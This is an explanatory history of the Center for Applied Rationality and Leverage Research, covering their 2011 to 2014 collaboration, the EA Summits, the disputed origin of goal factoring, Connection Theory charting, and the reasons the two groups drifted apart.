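# The Center for Applied Rationality and Leverage Research: their shared history and how it was re-examined

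## What were CFAR and Leverage Research, and what did they do together?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and Leverage Research are small nonprofits that developed alongside each other in the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 2010s. CFAR teaches reasoning techniques, mostly in workshops lasting a few days. Leverage, led by the philosopher Geoff Anders, spent its first eight and a half years on open-ended research into psychology and society, and its members tried the results on themselves.

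CFAR and Leverage both drew their people from the rationality community, a loose network around the website LessWrong, and from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of artificial intelligence and was called the Singularity Institute, or SingInst, until 2013.

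CFAR and Leverage interacted most from 2011 to 2014. Their shared history drew wide attention only in October 2021, after Zoe Curzi published an account of her time at Leverage. Later that month, Anders and Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, discussed that history on a Twitch stream. Much of the evidence comes from this conversation, in which two interested parties recalled events from seven to ten years earlier. Salamon warned at the start that she would get some of it wrong.

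### The two organisations

CFAR grew out of a problem at MIRI, where co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky kept finding that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk. In 2011 Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to address it. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates the incorporation papers to 18 July 2011, under the name Feynman Foundation. The present name became official on 10 July 2012, which is why CFAR's founding is usually dated to 2012. Julia Galef and Andrew Critch were also among the founders and early members.

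CFAR held seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017, and by July 2017 it counted 909 alumni. Its largest known backer was the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker close to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave it a two-year grant of $1,035,000 in 2016, another $1 million in 2018 and a final grant of $375,000 in February 2020. In December 2016 Salamon announced a new focus on AI safety. When the pandemic stopped large gatherings in 2020, the staff went on what they called a sabbatical, and by September they were trying individual coaching.

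Anders started Leverage in January 2011. He brought Connection Theory, a psychological theory he had worked out in 2008, and the group soon took up the very ambitious idea that researchers who understood people well enough could use that knowledge to improve themselves, become better at understanding people, and repeat the process. In a history and FAQ last updated in January 2023, Leverage Research reports that the first phase of the project had 45 people at its peak and involved 140 person-years of work and $3.8 million in spending by its nonprofit arms. A few technology entrepreneurs supplied most of the money.

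*Leverage Research: reviewing the basic facts*, an anonymous 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Leverage's spending from 2012 to 2016 at $2.02 million, with a link to the nonprofit's public filings, plus $310,000 for the associated Institute for Philosophical Research. A commenter added $388,000 for 2017. These figures are consistent with Leverage's own total, leaving about $1.1 million for 2011, 2018 and the first half of 2019. CFAR's two-year grant from 2016 alone was about half of what Leverage spent from 2012 to 2016.

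In June 2014 Leverage decided that psychologically informed training was its most promising line of work, and it turned down a $10 million venture fund to pursue this work. From then on, part of Leverage's work was training people, as CFAR did. Anders also ran Paradigm Academy, a for-profit sister company that trained individuals and helped start-ups.

Anders dissolved the project in June 2019, giving most of those involved a month's notice. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who joined Leverage that year, said at the time that its teams had developed their own cultures and plans, and that many members did not want the central direction the organisation now seemed to need. Leverage Research later also cited poor management and a line of psychological work, begun in 2018, that appeared to be harming some of the researchers. A much smaller institute kept the name. In January 2023 it was writing case studies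 in the history of science, distributing its old introspection methods to outside researchers, and organising events on what holds scientific fields back.

### From a visit to a teaching slot, 2011 to 2014

Anders met the people behind CFAR before it existed. He flew in to visit SingInst in March 2011, and by his account Salamon picked him up from the airport. In 2021 she didn't remember picking him up, but she remembered sitting with him in the Berkeley house where she lived at the time.

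Anders seems to have wanted much more than friendly relations. In the 2021 conversation he said that his first idea had been to merge the organisations, and that he had tried to become research director at MIRI. Salamon confirmed that he had sought a job there at the beginning. Neither explained why nothing came of it. In 2012 he proposed another merger to Will MacAskill of Giving What We Can, which then focused on global poverty. Anders remembered a reply like "good idea", after which nothing happened. MacAskill's account is missing, and a polite reply to such an early proposal may have meant little.

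The dates of the next contacts come from Anders, who listed them when he introduced himself on LessWrong after Leverage's break-up. He taught at the Rationality Boot Camp in June and July 2011, attended CFAR's workshop in July 2012, and was a guest instructor at CFAR from 2012 to 2014. This sequence is a little odd when compared with Rice and Naik's chronology, because Anders was already teaching in the programme CFAR came from (mid-June into August 2011) while its founders were still filing the papers, yet a year later he was an ordinary participant in the workshop (21 to 28 July 2012, less than two weeks after the change of name). He returned to teaching, apparently from November 2012, with a class on goal factoring, a way of splitting an activity into the goals it serves.

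It is unclear how much Anders taught. CFAR held sixteen main workshops in 2013 and 2014, and he did not say how many he appeared at. "Guest instructor from 2012 to 2014" could mean that he taught regularly or only on a handful of afternoons.

Anders said that Ben, a Leverage employee identified in the conversation only by first name, had also volunteered at CFAR workshops and had organised the rationality community's first solstice celebration while working at Leverage. Anders vaguely remembered Leverage hosting a book launch for MIRI at the home of the investor Luke Nosek, but was unsure whether it had been a joint event.

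The most ambitious joint plan of these years was THINK, The High Impact Network, which Leverage founded in 2012. Anders wanted Leverage to run it together with CFAR, Giving What We Can, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the poverty charity The Life You Can Save. In a 2018 reply under the *Leverage Research* post, he counted THINK among Leverage's contributions as the first network of EA student groups. In 2021 he said that the plan to run it jointly had not worked. Both statements can be true, because the student network existed without the planned coalition behind it. Someone who had helped with THINK as a student wrote in the 2018 thread that Leverage's part in it had been professional and thoughtful. This person thought the strategy was not the most effective one, because the founders had not foreseen how strongly people would come to identify with effective altruism itself.

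The two leaders agree that Leverage reached out to the other groups, and their agreement carries some weight because they dispute so much else. Anders claimed in 2021 that Leverage had tried hard to cooperate and that the other groups had not. Salamon said she remembered a number of concrete attempts from 2012 until 2014 or 2015, mostly projects meant to bring resources to both sides. She said that by local standards Leverage had been extraordinarily willing to propose such projects, and she could not immediately think of a caveat to add.

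### The EA Summits

The two groups were closest during a single week in 2013, when Leverage invited people from across the young effective altruism movement to stay together in its large house for the EA Summit. Salamon remembered about 50 people attending. Anders remembered about 60 and thought the event had lasted seven days. The guests came from CFAR, MIRI, Leverage and a number of EA groups overseas. Anders said the organisers had tried to balance the guest list between people interested in different parts of EA, and had flown several in from the United Kingdom.

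The speakers were prominent for so small a gathering. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a talk. The investor Peter Thiel came in person and, as Salamon recalled, stayed for several hours. The philosopher Peter Singer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn spoke by video link. CFAR taught what Anders described as a sort of half-workshop, the clearest case of CFAR contributing as an organisation to a Leverage event.

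Their memories differ on who represented the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Oxford-based organisation that later ran the movement's main conferences. Salamon had the impression that CEA was somehow represented, and asked about Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders. Anders said that Ord had not been there. He said some people affiliated with CEA had come, but its leading figures had been invited and did not attend. Salamon acknowledged that she might have made it up.

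She was much surer about the effect. By her account, the groups believed in cooperating before the Summit but did little of it. After a week in one house, people felt they had a common project, and several who had arrived sceptical of AI risk left taking it seriously. There had always been some distrust of Leverage, but she said it was at "a local low point" right after that week. She noted that others might not share her impression. Still, she had become a critic of Anders by the time she said this and had no obvious reason to flatter his event.

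Leverage had several motives for this. In 2021 Anders stressed the wish to get the different groups working together. In 2019 Hesketh-Rowe had said that Leverage's leaders concluded the other organisations would not put enough effort into growing the movement, so they went ahead on their own with conferences and other projects. She listed this among Leverage's mistakes. Leverage Research says its work for the EA movement was also partly a search for people to hire. These accounts don't contradict Anders, but they suggest that the 2013 Summit was a Leverage project that CFAR joined on friendly terms, rather than one the two organisations planned as partners.

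In 2014 Leverage split the event into a week-long retreat, this time at a retreat venue, and a separate two-day Summit. Attendance was much larger and the crowd more mixed. Salamon liked the 2014 events but thought the retreat had lost something because the guests no longer lived under one roof, and Anders agreed. At the Summit, the two had a heated argument about dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct.

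Leverage then handed the series to CEA, which renamed it EA Global. In his 2018 reply under the *Leverage Research* post, Anders claimed only that Leverage had helped with operations at EA Global in 2015. Oliver Habryka, who interned at Leverage in 2014 and later ran LessWrong, said in 2021 that Leverage had been closely involved in almost all of the EA Global conferences. Their accounts may differ because one counts Leverage as an organisation and the other counts the individuals around it.

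There is little evidence of joint activity between CFAR and Leverage themselves after 2014. Anders's guest teaching ended that year, and he placed the sense of being on the same team in the same period. But Salamon recalled going to his house for conversations several times, she guessed in 2016 or 2017, and said she had often learned from them.

### The Pareto Fellowship

The Pareto Fellowship of summer 2016 mainly linked Leverage with CEA, though it is often mentioned as a further link between CFAR and Leverage. It was officially a CEA programme for promising young people, mostly of undergraduate age. Leverage and Paradigm Academy gave it staff time and other resources. According to one fellow, the participants lived in the Leverage house for about three months, went through a series of trainings, and then applied them in a project with a mentor. The same fellow wrote that some participants,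 perhaps most, did not know Leverage was involved until they arrived and found out where they would be staying.

Most of the training used Leverage's ideas, but it also included sped-up versions of a CFAR workshop and an 80,000 Hours workshop. CFAR probably did not teach its part, because the fellow named only Leverage staff and CEA staff close to Leverage as teachers. Other people most likely taught a condensed version of CFAR's material, which hundreds of workshop alumni knew first-hand by 2016. A CFAR instructor could have visited, but that would not mean CFAR ran part of the programme.

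Opinions of the fellowship vary. Leverage Research reports that participants described very positive experiences, and considers the summer a success partly because it hired 4 of the 18 fellows. Jordan Alexander, one of the fellows, also described a good experience, in an account that a friend at Leverage had requested. The fellow who described the living arrangements thought that most of the group had found the programme really useful in some ways and "weird and sketchy" in others, and that it had felt a bit like a recruiting drive.

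Two applicants were more critical in comments on the *Leverage Research* post. During the call, their interviewers had asked them to try belief reporting, Leverage's introspective test of whether a person really believes a statement. One applicant, using notes made right after the interview, said that this part took about 25 minutes and that the interview as a whole left them feeling humiliated. These complaints concern the use of Leverage's methods in a CEA selection process and do not involve CFAR.

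### Who crossed from one group to the other

It helps to group the people who linked CFAR and Leverage by what they did, because a salaried job is a much closer connection than a guest lecture.

- Guest teachers: Anders at the 2011 Boot Camp and then at CFAR from 2012 to 2014, and in the other direction the CFAR staff who taught at the 2013 Summit.
- Volunteers: Ben, and arguably Anders again. In 2021 Anders described his own part in CFAR's workshops as volunteering, which suggests that the guest instructor was not on the payroll.
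- Interns: Habryka, at Leverage in 2014. The new version of LessWrong that he helped to build was, in 2018, legally under CFAR's umbrella, though it worked as an independent organisation. He is the nearest thing to a person with a formal position on both sides, and the positions were years apart.
- Employees: no confirmed case of anyone with a permanent job at both, whether at once or in succession.

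There is almost no evidence that CFAR and Leverage shared permanent staff. Rice and Naik's chronology lists CFAR's leaders up to 2020 as Galef, Salamon, Pete Michaud and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, and Leverage's accounts of itself do not mention any of them as an employee. A junior employee could still have moved between the two without leaving a public trace, but the people best placed to know of such moves did not mention any. In his 2018 reply under the *Leverage Research* post, Anders wrote that CFAR was Leverage's largest competitor for talent within effective altruism, though he added that in practice the two had not competed much. Salamon complained in 2021 that Anders had been recruiting her junior colleagues, but she explained that she meant winning them over to his ideas, not luring them away from their jobs.

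CFAR and Leverage shared an audience. Tara MacAulay, a former head of CEA, had attended a CFAR workshop and a Paradigm training weekend, and thought the Paradigm one was perhaps more useful. Leverage had much closer staff ties to CEA than to CFAR. Habryka said that Leverage and CEA had shared staff for about four years. In at least two of the cases people cite, the person left CEA before joining Leverage. Hesketh-Rowe, who ran CEA in 2018, and Kerry Vaughan, who worked there from 2014, both left in early 2019 and joined Leverage only after the original project had ended. The Pareto Fellowship is better evidence for Habryka's claim, since CEA and Leverage staff worked side by side on it.

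## Which techniques did they share, and who invented goal factoring?

Goal factoring is the only technique for which there is good evidence that both CFAR and Leverage taught it. Both groups also drew on Focusing, a method of introspection from a 1978 book by Eugene Gendlin, but using the same book is a weaker link than one group teaching the other's class. In an undated notice for a mini-workshop, CFAR lists Focusing next to goal factoring among its traditional classes. Leverage Research notes that belief reporting, which it developed in 2014, has some similarities to Focusing.

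### How goal factoring works

People mostly do things for the sake of something else, so it is worth checking whether they could get the same results more cheaply. CFAR's handbook chapter, *Goal Factoring*, illustrates this with two shoppers who reach for the last orange at a market. One needs only the peel, for mulled wine, and the other wants to eat the fruit, so both can have everything they came for. The method has five steps:

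1. Choose an activity, preferably one that is frequent or costly, or whose purpose has become unclear.
2. Prepare to accept any answer, including that the activity is already the best option. Reluctance to imagine dropping it may point to a goal you haven't admitted to.
3. Write down the goals the activity serves, including unflattering ones about status. Then try the "button test": imagine a button that would meet every goal on the list without the activity. If you hesitate to press it, something is missing from the list.
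4. Look for other ways to meet the goals, one goal at a time, and then try to combine them.
5. Picture the new plan in detail and ask whether you would really follow it.

The chapter's worked example comes from Valentine Smith, a co-founder of CFAR, who was teaching, writing dissertations and running rationality seminars while commuting between two cities. He had begun to feel that the hours he spent grading were wasted. He listed its purposes: giving students feedback, measuring how well he taught, showing that he cared and was competent, and motivating the class. Then he imagined the button, hesitated, and added to the list, which the chapter counts as six goals.

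Next he listed alternatives, sensible or not, such as paying someone else to grade, giving everyone the same mark, or assigning marks at random and seeing whether handling the complaints took less time than grading. He settled on having students grade themselves during the test. They worked on a problem in black pen for about ten minutes, switched to red pen to correct their work when he projected the solution, and then went on to the next problem. After a few rounds of fixes, this met all six goals with much less effort.

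Smith's diagram also showed the costs of grading, and while going through the alternatives he noticed another cost, which was that he and his students waited too long to find out whether they were on track. A shorter guide, also called *Goal Factoring*, from the 30-part course Hammertime, has people write down their aversions to an activity in the same step as its goals. The aversions matter because someone who wants to get fit but hates being seen running needs a different kind of exercise that serves the same goal.

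The handbook rates the evidence for the technique as "anecdotally strong", which seems fair if it means many alumni like it. But CFAR picked Smith's success for its own handbook, and the chapter gives no count of people who tried the method and got nothing from it.

### Connection Theory and charting

Leverage's diagrams came with a theory of the mind called Connection Theory, which explains what people do by their basic goals (Anders's early term was "intrinsic goods") and their beliefs about how to reach them. Leverage Research's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024), which Anders wrote, restates most of its rules. According to the theory, people act in line with what they believe will happen. Their beliefs change to explain what they sense, in the most elegant way available locally, and only where they are paying attention. The boldest rule is that people always believe their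 basic goals will be achieved, so if evidence threatens one of those goals, their beliefs should change until the goal looks safe again. The theory does not cover emotions.

Charting applies the theory to one person. A facilitator asks the person to name something they do, then repeatedly asks "What is good about that?" The answers form a "white chain", with the action at the top, intermediate goals beneath it and a basic goal at the bottom. "Gray chains" record what the person believes they cannot do or bring about, because a sense of powerlessness often explains why someone takes a roundabout route to a goal. The facilitator also notes beliefs that seem odd given the person's evidence. Finished charts had 150 to 950 nodes. Each took about 40 hours to make at first, and later a few hours.

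A prediction from a chart has the form "if a person with this chart comes to believe X, they will do Y". In early exchanges on LessWrong, Anders used a sample chart of someone who sometimes tried to improve when playing video games and sometimes played without trying to. He predicted from the chart that this person would stop playing without trying to improve if they came to believe they stably had the ability to be cool, as they understood coolness. The theory would be false if the person reported having that ability and reported still playing without trying to improve.

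This is a concrete test, but it has weak points. The same person reports both the belief and the behaviour, and a failed prediction might only mean that the chart was wrong. Anders recognised part of the problem, writing that almost any theory can survive bad data with enough patches, and that having to keep revising people's intrinsic goods would be a serious warning sign. By 2024 the standard seems to have loosened. Anders reports in the summary that the researchers found no violations of the rules, and he expects newcomers to meet apparent counterexamples that prove mistaken after a brief look. It is hard to see what could falsify the theory if researchers start with that expectation.

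When a commenter asked for a bold prediction that had come true, Anders described his own case. For at least two years before January 2009, he had procrastinated for one to three hours a day on internet news sites. After making his first chart, he predicted that he would stop if he found another way to learn about the world without interfering with his other intrinsic goods, including his social acceptance and his relationships with his family. He set up such an alternative in January 2009 and, by his account, the habit ended.

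Anders granted that willpower could also explain this. That is a serious alternative, because the inventor of a theory has a strong motive to make its first prediction come true. PJ Eby, another commenter, objected that psychologists have long looked for the hidden benefits of bad habits, so the prediction was less bold than Anders thought. Eby also argued that a detailed model of one person will usually beat a generic model of everybody, whether or not Connection Theory is true. This second objection seems right, because the prediction needed the chart but hardly any of the theory. Anders also credited the theory with letting him work more than 13 hours a day for over two years, and that claim has the same problem.

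Anders wrote of the theory, "I believe it is false; my concern is with how useful it is." Leverage's main researcher on the theory agreed, and said in 2012 that the published evidence came from preliminary work Anders had done alone. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute suspected the useful part was the charting, which he saw as a particularly thorough way of clarifying goals and applying consequentialism (judging actions by their results). He thought twelve hours of this with an experienced guide might well help people, and that Leverage should drop the theory.

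### How charting and goal factoring compare

Charting sounds a lot like goal factoring to Muehlhauser, and the two do have a common core. In both, a person starts from an action, asks what it is good for, draws the links from means to ends, and then checks the answers against a gut reaction (with the button test in goal factoring and belief reporting in later charting). Anders in effect goal factored his news habit when he worked out what the reading gave him and got it another way.

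Goal factoring and charting also differ a lot, though. Goal factoring deals with one activity, and CFAR teaches it as something people do alone. In charting, which is closer to therapy, a facilitator tries to map everything a person regularly does and why. A LessWrong commenter who had attended a workshop where Anders taught goal factoring thought these differences outweighed the similarities.

They also have different aims. Someone who factors a goal wants a better plan, and the last step allows for the chance that they won't follow it. A chart is supposed to show which belief to change in order to change the behaviour. Goal factoring would work just as well if all of Connection Theory's rules were false.

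### Who had it first?

The 2018 post *Leverage Research* lists CFAR's class on goal factoring among Leverage's contributions to the rationality community. A CFAR employee replied that this was a bit misleading. The employee said that Leverage had developed a version inspired by Connection Theory and taught it at some early workshops, but that CFAR's staff had developed theirs separately, from an attempt to teach applied consequentialism. The employee was not around at the time and was relaying what longer-serving colleagues said.

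Participants in a LessWrong discussion gave other versions. One understood that Anders and Andrew Critch had each invented the technique, and had even used the same diagramming software. Another had never heard of independent invention. This person remembered everyone at CFAR describing Anders as a guest instructor who taught a Leverage technique, and thought he had been the first to teach it there, in about 2013. Someone else gave more exact dates, which contradict this. Put together with the other dated evidence, they give the following order:

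- 2008: Anders develops the original version of charting, according to Leverage Research.
- 2011: Anders teaches a version to at least one person, who later recalled drawing actions and goals as boxes in a program called yEd, with arrows meaning "achieves or helps to achieve".
- Before May 2012: the announcement *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* offers places at CFAR's first three workshops. The planned content includes using "fungibility" to achieve goals, which presumably meant swapping one means for another that serves the same end.
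- May 2012: Salamon and Smith teach the technique at the first workshop. The schedule calls the class "Microeconomics 1: How to have goals", but they already call the technique goal factoring among themselves.
- July 2012: Anders attends the third workshop as a participant.
- November 2012: Anders teaches the class at the fourth workshop, where it is called "Goal Factoring" for the first time.

One commenter is the only source for the May and November entries. But the announcement, written before any of the workshops took place, supports the claim that CFAR was planning something like this before Anders attended. The workshop dates in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* also fit.

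The dated evidence supports the CFAR employee's claim that CFAR had a class before Anders taught one there. It does not show that CFAR came up with the idea independently, because Anders had been in contact with Salamon and her colleagues since 2011 and they could have picked it up from him. The commenter who gave the exact dates did not know whether they had.

The claim that Critch invented goal factoring has the least evidence. Critch said in a March 2014 video that he had developed aversion factoring, the companion technique for dealing with whatever puts a person off an activity, and people may have confused the two.

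CFAR's handbook describes goal factoring as a straightforward use of reductionism that does not come from any particular body of psychological research. This fits the employee's account, but it is CFAR's own description, and the chapter credits neither Anders nor Critch. Most likely, Anders had a version of the method before CFAR did, but CFAR was the first to have a class on it, and the class Anders taught from November 2012 drew on both. Independent invention is quite plausible for an idea this simple. Eby pointed out that a business tool, the Current Reality Tree, already mapped causes and effects in a similar way.

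### Did Leverage's psychology research produce results?

Goal factoring is weak evidence for Leverage's psychology research, since CFAR may not have needed Leverage to come up with it. Many people tried Leverage's other methods. In a 2019 comment under the *Leverage Research* post, Hesketh-Rowe passed on a rough estimate that Leverage and Paradigm Academy had given about 400 people some training and worked in depth with about 60. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post from September 2021, roughly groups charting with several existing psychotherapies. Some people inside Leverage reported harm from charting, but the post's author knew people outside Leverage who had done it with a Paradigm coach and said it had helped them greatly. Most therapies can produce testimonials like these, so the testimonials don't show that Connection Theory added anything.

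Leverage Research makes much bigger claims in the 2024 summary. It reports that people could learn dramatically faster and become substantially smarter, and that some researchers could read other people's beliefs through touch or remotely. Anders concedes there that past data cannot provide solid enough evidence for such claims, and he invites outsiders to repeat the work.

The researchers tested charts partly by checking belief reports before and after an intervention, but they also found that investigators could sometimes change a person's belief reports just by changing their own intentions. Anders thinks such effects are fairly easy to spot when the beliefs are conscious. If the effect is real, though, a researcher who hopes for a particular result could distort the reports they collect. Lasting changes in behaviour would be better evidence, but the summary contains no controlled comparison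 that would show them.

Jeff Kaufman, who had known several of Leverage's early members through Boston-area meetups, published an assessment in October 2022. Many former members believed they had made deep and important discoveries, but he found nothing to support this in the original paper on Connection Theory or in four research reports that Anders had since released. He accepted that people sometimes don't write up valuable results, but thought it more likely that Leverage had made no discoveries on that level.

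Kaufman's explanation was that Leverage had cut itself off from feedback. After Connection Theory was received coolly, the group stopped seeing publication as a way to get useful criticism, and its members soon felt that outsiders lacked the background to judge their work. By then they could no longer tell whether their findings were new or valuable. Kaufman did not think they were poor thinkers, and said that people without good feedback very often do useless work while believing it is useful. Leverage staff commented on his drafts and corrected some errors, but still disagreed with his conclusion.

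Kaufman and Anders bet on their disagreement. Anders wins if, by 1 October 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on the pre-2019 research has at least 100 citations from people who have never worked for Leverage. The loser gives $100 to a charity of the winner's choice. Citations measure influence rather than truth, but 100 is not many for research that is supposed to start a new field. Kaufman's example of such a paper, *Concrete Problems*, had 1,644 after six years.

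## Why did the two groups drift apart?

Anders and Salamon tried to answer this question in their Twitch conversation of 23 October 2021. Technical problems destroyed most of the video. The audio resurfaced within about two weeks, and a LessWrong user posted it with a transcript and the last two hours of the viewers' chat. The transcriber had to guess where the chat messages belonged because they had no timestamps, so a message that looks like a reply to Anders or Salamon may not be one.

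The two leaders' memories are most credible where one of them admitted something awkward or someone in the chat remembered the same thing, and least credible about each other's motives.

Some viewers wondered why Anders and Salamon weren't discussing Curzi's allegations. Anders had asked beforehand to concentrate on the earlier history, and Salamon said that period was also easier to talk about. Habryka added in the chat that CFAR and Leverage had mostly stopped dealing with each other before the strangest events Curzi described. If he is right, those events didn't cause the groups to drift apart.

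### Research and recruiting

Anders said he engaged less with CFAR once it was doing less research. When Leverage considered working with another group, it looked at how much original research the group did, because it might learn from that research. Salamon agreed that CFAR was not doing much psychological research of the kind Leverage wanted. She added that many people at CFAR had been curious about what Leverage was finding and whether it was any good.

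This probably explains part of Anders's loss of interest, but neither of them said when CFAR's research declined. It also leaves out what CFAR could learn from Leverage. Leverage Research (2023) dates its policies of partial secrecy to April 2012, before Anders taught his first class at a CFAR workshop. Even with a large research programme, CFAR would have had trouble exchanging results with Leverage.

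Salamon's explanation was harsher, and she introduced it as a "jerk story" that cast Anders as the bad guy. She said he had been building an empire he could control, believing it would lead to good things. In her account, CFAR's leaders were not much use to him, and she was partly a resource and partly an obstacle. Junior staff were more promising because he could dominate them intellectually and they would follow his ideas. She had also heard from a couple of them that he was saying bad things about her and CFAR.

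Anders readily believed he had said such things, and apologised in case he had been in the wrong. Salamon said the remarks hadn't been particularly false and that she had probably been partly silly to be upset. She thought her better objection was that the criticism had not reached her in a natural way.

Anders responded to the larger charge by saying he could tell the same story without the sinister theme. He asked how winning people over to his ideas differed from a constructive conversation in which both sides change their minds. Salamon thought the two were quite different but didn't explain how. One plausible test is whether the persuader is also open to persuasion, and she complained that Anders had not been.

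He also asked her how the charge fit with his early attempts to merge the organisations, and with his view that a much bigger Giving What We Can would help everyone, since some of the people it attracted would move on to other causes. She replied that he hadn't seemed controlling at first but had become so later. The merger attempts are weak evidence either way, because a merger could also have given him more control.

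A viewer who had attended the 2013 Summit suspected that much of the friction between the groups came from Leverage overstepping boundaries when it recruited, and Habryka said he remembered tension about this from 2014 to 2016. Leverage Research describes practices that could easily have caused it. Its staff searched through many communities for people who could persist despite opposition and cope with large changes in their view of the world, rather than advertising jobs and waiting for applicants.

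Someone approached in this way might not realise that Leverage was assessing them. *Leverage Research*, the critical 2018 post, cites an attendee who said that staff secretly discussed each participant in the Pareto Fellowship in a separate Slack channel. Leverage staff later confirmed that they discussed possible hires on Slack, and said that messages about workshop attendees usually concerned arranging their training.

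Laurenson, a writer who later befriended several former members, had a similar experience. She recalls in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, a fact-checked history from July 2026, that a Leverage subgroup asked to interview her in 2017 because she was an "epic person". Years later a member told her that Leverage's archives held a file on her.

Leverage was looking for recruits in places where other people thought they were just attending a workshop or having a chat, which makes Salamon's suspicion easier to understand. But none of this establishes what Anders wanted from CFAR's junior staff.

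### The donor list

Salamon conceded that Leverage had been unusually willing to collaborate, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story of Leverage holding itself apart. While making the concession, she noticed an urge to add a "but", which she traced to disliking how the admission rearranged everyone's egos. She kept looking for a real objection and came up with an old complaint that Leverage had tried to steal "our donors", but she warned that bringing it up might be a rationalisation.

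Habryka remembered that Leverage had contacted several people on a list of MIRI's top donors, which upset some people. He agreed with them for a while, but by 2021 he thought they had been more or less wrong. Salamon didn't remember the details, but she recalled, with some irony, that the incident had served at the time as proof that Leverage was "bad and out to get us". She thought the real problem was something else.

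Leverage Research gives this dispute more weight than she did. It names competition over funding as the main source of conflict with the rationality community, and competition over talent as the main source with effective altruism. It reports raising $8,000 from one MIRI donor in 2013, and getting money from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund between 2018 and 2020. It says these sums were small for the donors and the rationalist organisations, but that its fundraising still caused them a lot of anxiety.

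The funding circles overlapped more than the $8,000 figure suggests. Laurenson reports that Anders pitched Jaan Tallinn at a Singularity Summit, part of a conference series that Peter Thiel had co-founded with Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Anders soon raised $100,000 from Tallinn and then hundreds of thousands from Thiel. Most small nonprofits in MIRI's position would worry about a rival that raised this much from people around their events, even if none of that money would otherwise have gone to them.

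### The argument about dualism

Anders thought he had already failed a test in March 2011, when Salamon picked him up from the airport. By his account, she dismissed him on philosophical grounds within thirty seconds, or perhaps sixty. Salamon couldn't remember this but believed him.

Anders's apparent sympathy for dualism caused the trouble. Descartes, dualism's best-known defender, argued that he could doubt whether he had a body but not that he was thinking, so his mind must be distinct from his body. Naturalists reject this because they think minds belong to the same natural world as everything else, and those who are also reductionists think the workings of a mind's physical parts fully explain it. Most of the rationality community takes some version of this view for granted, and one viewer remarked that the tone and volume of Yudkowsky's writing would have discouraged a dualist from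 speaking up. In 2021, Anders said he was not even a dualist.

The heated argument between Anders and Salamon at the 2014 Summit had a lasting effect on some who heard it. Habryka, then an intern at Leverage, said it had alienated him from the people around him and was a big part of why he distanced himself. Kerry Vaughan, who was also there, never understood why the reaction was so strong. He said that Will MacAskill repeatedly cited the argument as his most definitive criticism of Leverage. Nobody in 2021 recounted what each side had argued, so it is hard to say who had the better case.

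Habryka said the subject mattered to him because he gathers knowledge in many ways, from experiments to emotions to deferring to experts, and assuming they all concern one physical world lets him check them against each other. A group that acts on strange ideas without this check frightened him. Another viewer, from MIRI, considered Cartesian thinking a trap with many further consequences and admitted to writing people off for it, in the sense of not expecting amazing things from them. This person had also avoided Leverage for a separate reason, its low status, and regretted that.

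A third viewer argued that dualism was bad because it could lead people to hold "demonic seances". Vaughan objected that people can believe in dualism without thinking that anything is possible. His objection seems right, especially as Anders denied being a dualist. Another suggestion was that the dispute was partly about words, since someone can say that beliefs or algorithms aren't material things and still think that everything follows physical law. Habryka agreed, with many caveats.

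Anders replied that a single belief is poor grounds for dismissing a person. He said people sometimes claim that anyone who believes in God must be a bad thinker, and then have trouble explaining Newton, who believed in God. He wanted critics to show a strong link between the belief and some other fault.

Salamon still thought it might be fair to "dock points", but she regretted having written him off. She saw "something like cowardice" in how she had responded to him, because she had been afraid that her own group would reject her. Without that fear, she would have been more curious about why a smart person believed something that seemed dumb to her. Instead, she treated him as a weirdo to keep at a distance. Because she was confessing a fault, this is some of the best evidence in the conversation, and it suggests that group loyalty explains part of the distance between the groups that people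 attributed to philosophy.

Philosophy can't fully explain the drift, though. Anders supposedly failed Salamon's test in March 2011, yet he taught in the Boot Camp that summer and was a guest instructor at CFAR from 2012. The 2014 argument fits the timing of the drift much better, but the recruiting complaints had also begun by then.

### Criticism and secrecy

Anders theorized that two groups both become insular when each has a complaint about the other and doesn't express it, even if both complaints are justified. His example was Leverage's website, which contained a lot of information in 2011. It drew plenty of criticism and little positive interest, and by about 2015 Leverage had cut it to a single page.

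Someone also appears to have asked the Internet Archive to remove the old versions. Habryka had asked about this years before, and recalled that people at Leverage were tired of critics quoting old material out of context. One example was the statement that Connection Theory was a complete theory of psychology, which the theory's defenders said described an ambition.

The viewer who had raised the recruiting complaint saw an arms race in which critics looked for damaging details, Leverage withheld details that might look damaging, and each side gave the other more reason to continue. Another viewer pointed out that rationalists love uncovering hidden truths, so taking down a website was bound to make some of them assume Leverage had something to hide.

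This account of the later years is convincing, but criticism didn't start the secrecy. Leverage Research says its 2012 policies were meant to protect privacy and prevent misuse of its psychological research, and concedes that they made its communication extremely confusing to the communities it recruited from. Laurenson describes a 2015 training exercise in secrecy, in which Anders told established members to hide certain information from new trainees living in the same building. He told the trainees to find it out, but they failed. Anders had been worried about newcomers learning proprietary information such as donor lists.

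Leverage also faced hostility. Anders said that its staff got "tons of negative stuff" from people as soon as they joined. Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, knew about this, and said she had been afraid to say positive things about Leverage that she believed, because people would get angry with her. She therefore said fewer of them, so outsiders heard a more negative account of Leverage than she thought was accurate.

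After the break-up, Leverage tried to reverse course. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe wrote that she didn't expect Leverage to have much direct involvement in effective altruism, but wanted better communication between the two. Anders had begun a series of essays on Leverage's history to help outsiders understand the organisation.

### Narrative addiction

Salamon saw the split as part of a wider pattern. As she remembered it, the organisations around effective altruism were all friends in 2013, but most later drifted away from most of the others. CFAR and CEA also drifted apart, though they remained polite. She said most organisations don't think most of the others' work is very good.

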